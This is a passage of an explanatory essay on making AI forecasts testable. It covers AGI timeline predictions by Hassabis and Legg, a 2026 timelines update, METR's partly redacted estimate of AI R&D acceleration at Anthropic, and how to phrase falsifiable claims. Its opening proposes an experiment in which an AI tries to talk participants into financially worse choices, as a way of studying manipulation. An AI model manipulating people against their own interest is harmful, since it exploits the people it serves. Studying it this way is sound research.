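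In a proper test, trained persuaders and an AI would each try to talk people into a choice that leaves them worse off. Economists could do this safely with small sums, for example by paying both kinds of persuader whenever a participant picks the worse of two investments. Until someone runs such a test, the part of the prediction about self-interest is neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Forecasts that AGI is close

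People who predict that machines will soon match human skills should give the same details. In late 2026, two founders of Google DeepMind gave short timelines for AGI. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do.

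Legg and Hassabis forecast different things. Hardly anybody could have derived general relativity in 1911, so a system could meet Legg's definition and fail Hassabis's test by a wide margin. Legg gives a date and a probability, but judges could disagree about which things people can typically do. Hassabis's test is much clearer, though it would require a training set with no trace of later physics. Neither forecast can be compared directly with the LEAP experts' median date of 2050, which used a third definition.

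In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Until recently Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent. The group moved the date earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI itself.

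METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate of progress. Two years of progress at the old rate would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that rate and 8 months at 3 times, so the range matters a great deal to a forecast for 2027. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusion. The estimate is still evidence, since METR saw the data and Anthropic couldn't redact METR's main conclusions about risk, but it is weaker than a published measurement.

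Short forecasts also depend on things outside the laboratory. If a company triples its spending on computing every year, it spends 243 times as much after five years, and at some point investors will refuse to pay. There also have to be enough chips and electricity. Researchers have to keep getting more help from AI without being held up by work it does badly, such as choosing what to study. Governments or companies may also decide to slow down. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Nguyen and Fithian note that a possible slowdown was front-page news in the United States in summer 2026.

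These conditions can lower a forecast a lot. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80 percent chance by 2029 if investment, computing power and AI-assisted research all keep growing, and a 20 percent chance if any of them stops growing. If each has an 85 percent chance of continuing to grow, independently of the others, there is a 61 percent chance that all three do, and the overall chance of AGI by 2029 is 57 percent.

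### Making a near-term limit testable

A limit claim about the next few years can be tested if it names the obstacle, the date, the standard and a probability, and if its author says in advance which result would change her mind. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction could be rewritten like this, with numbers invented for the example:

> Geopolitical events are so hard to predict from public information that trained people already forecast them almost as well as possible. So there is a 75 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, no AI system will have beaten a team of ten superforecasters by an average of 0.02 or more over 400 geopolitical questions.

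If the gap between the two Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.1, the average over 400 independent questions has a standard error of 0.005, so a true gap of 0.02 would be easy to see. If the AI clearly won, that would show that people weren't close to the limit, and the author should then give up her reason, not just postpone her date. A clear win for the people wouldn't confirm her reason, because the AI might just be bad at forecasting. The best evidence for her reason would be AI systems catching up with the team and then staying level with it while getting better at other things.

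Someone who attributes AI's poor judgement to a lack of quick feedback could similarly predict that METR's staff will find fewer than one in ten AI-designed tests useful until the end of 2027. If models do better only after developers pay thousands of experts to grade such designs, her date will have been wrong but her explanation will look right. If they do better without new feedback, her explanation will have been wrong too.

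Someone who expects AGI by 2028 because time horizons are growing quickly should also name a result that would count against that forecast. For example, horizons on checkable tasks might grow another tenfold by the end of 2027, while METR's staff still find the AI-designed tests useless and the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's own research work is still under an hour. The trend would then have continued for another year without carrying over to the work it was used to predict.
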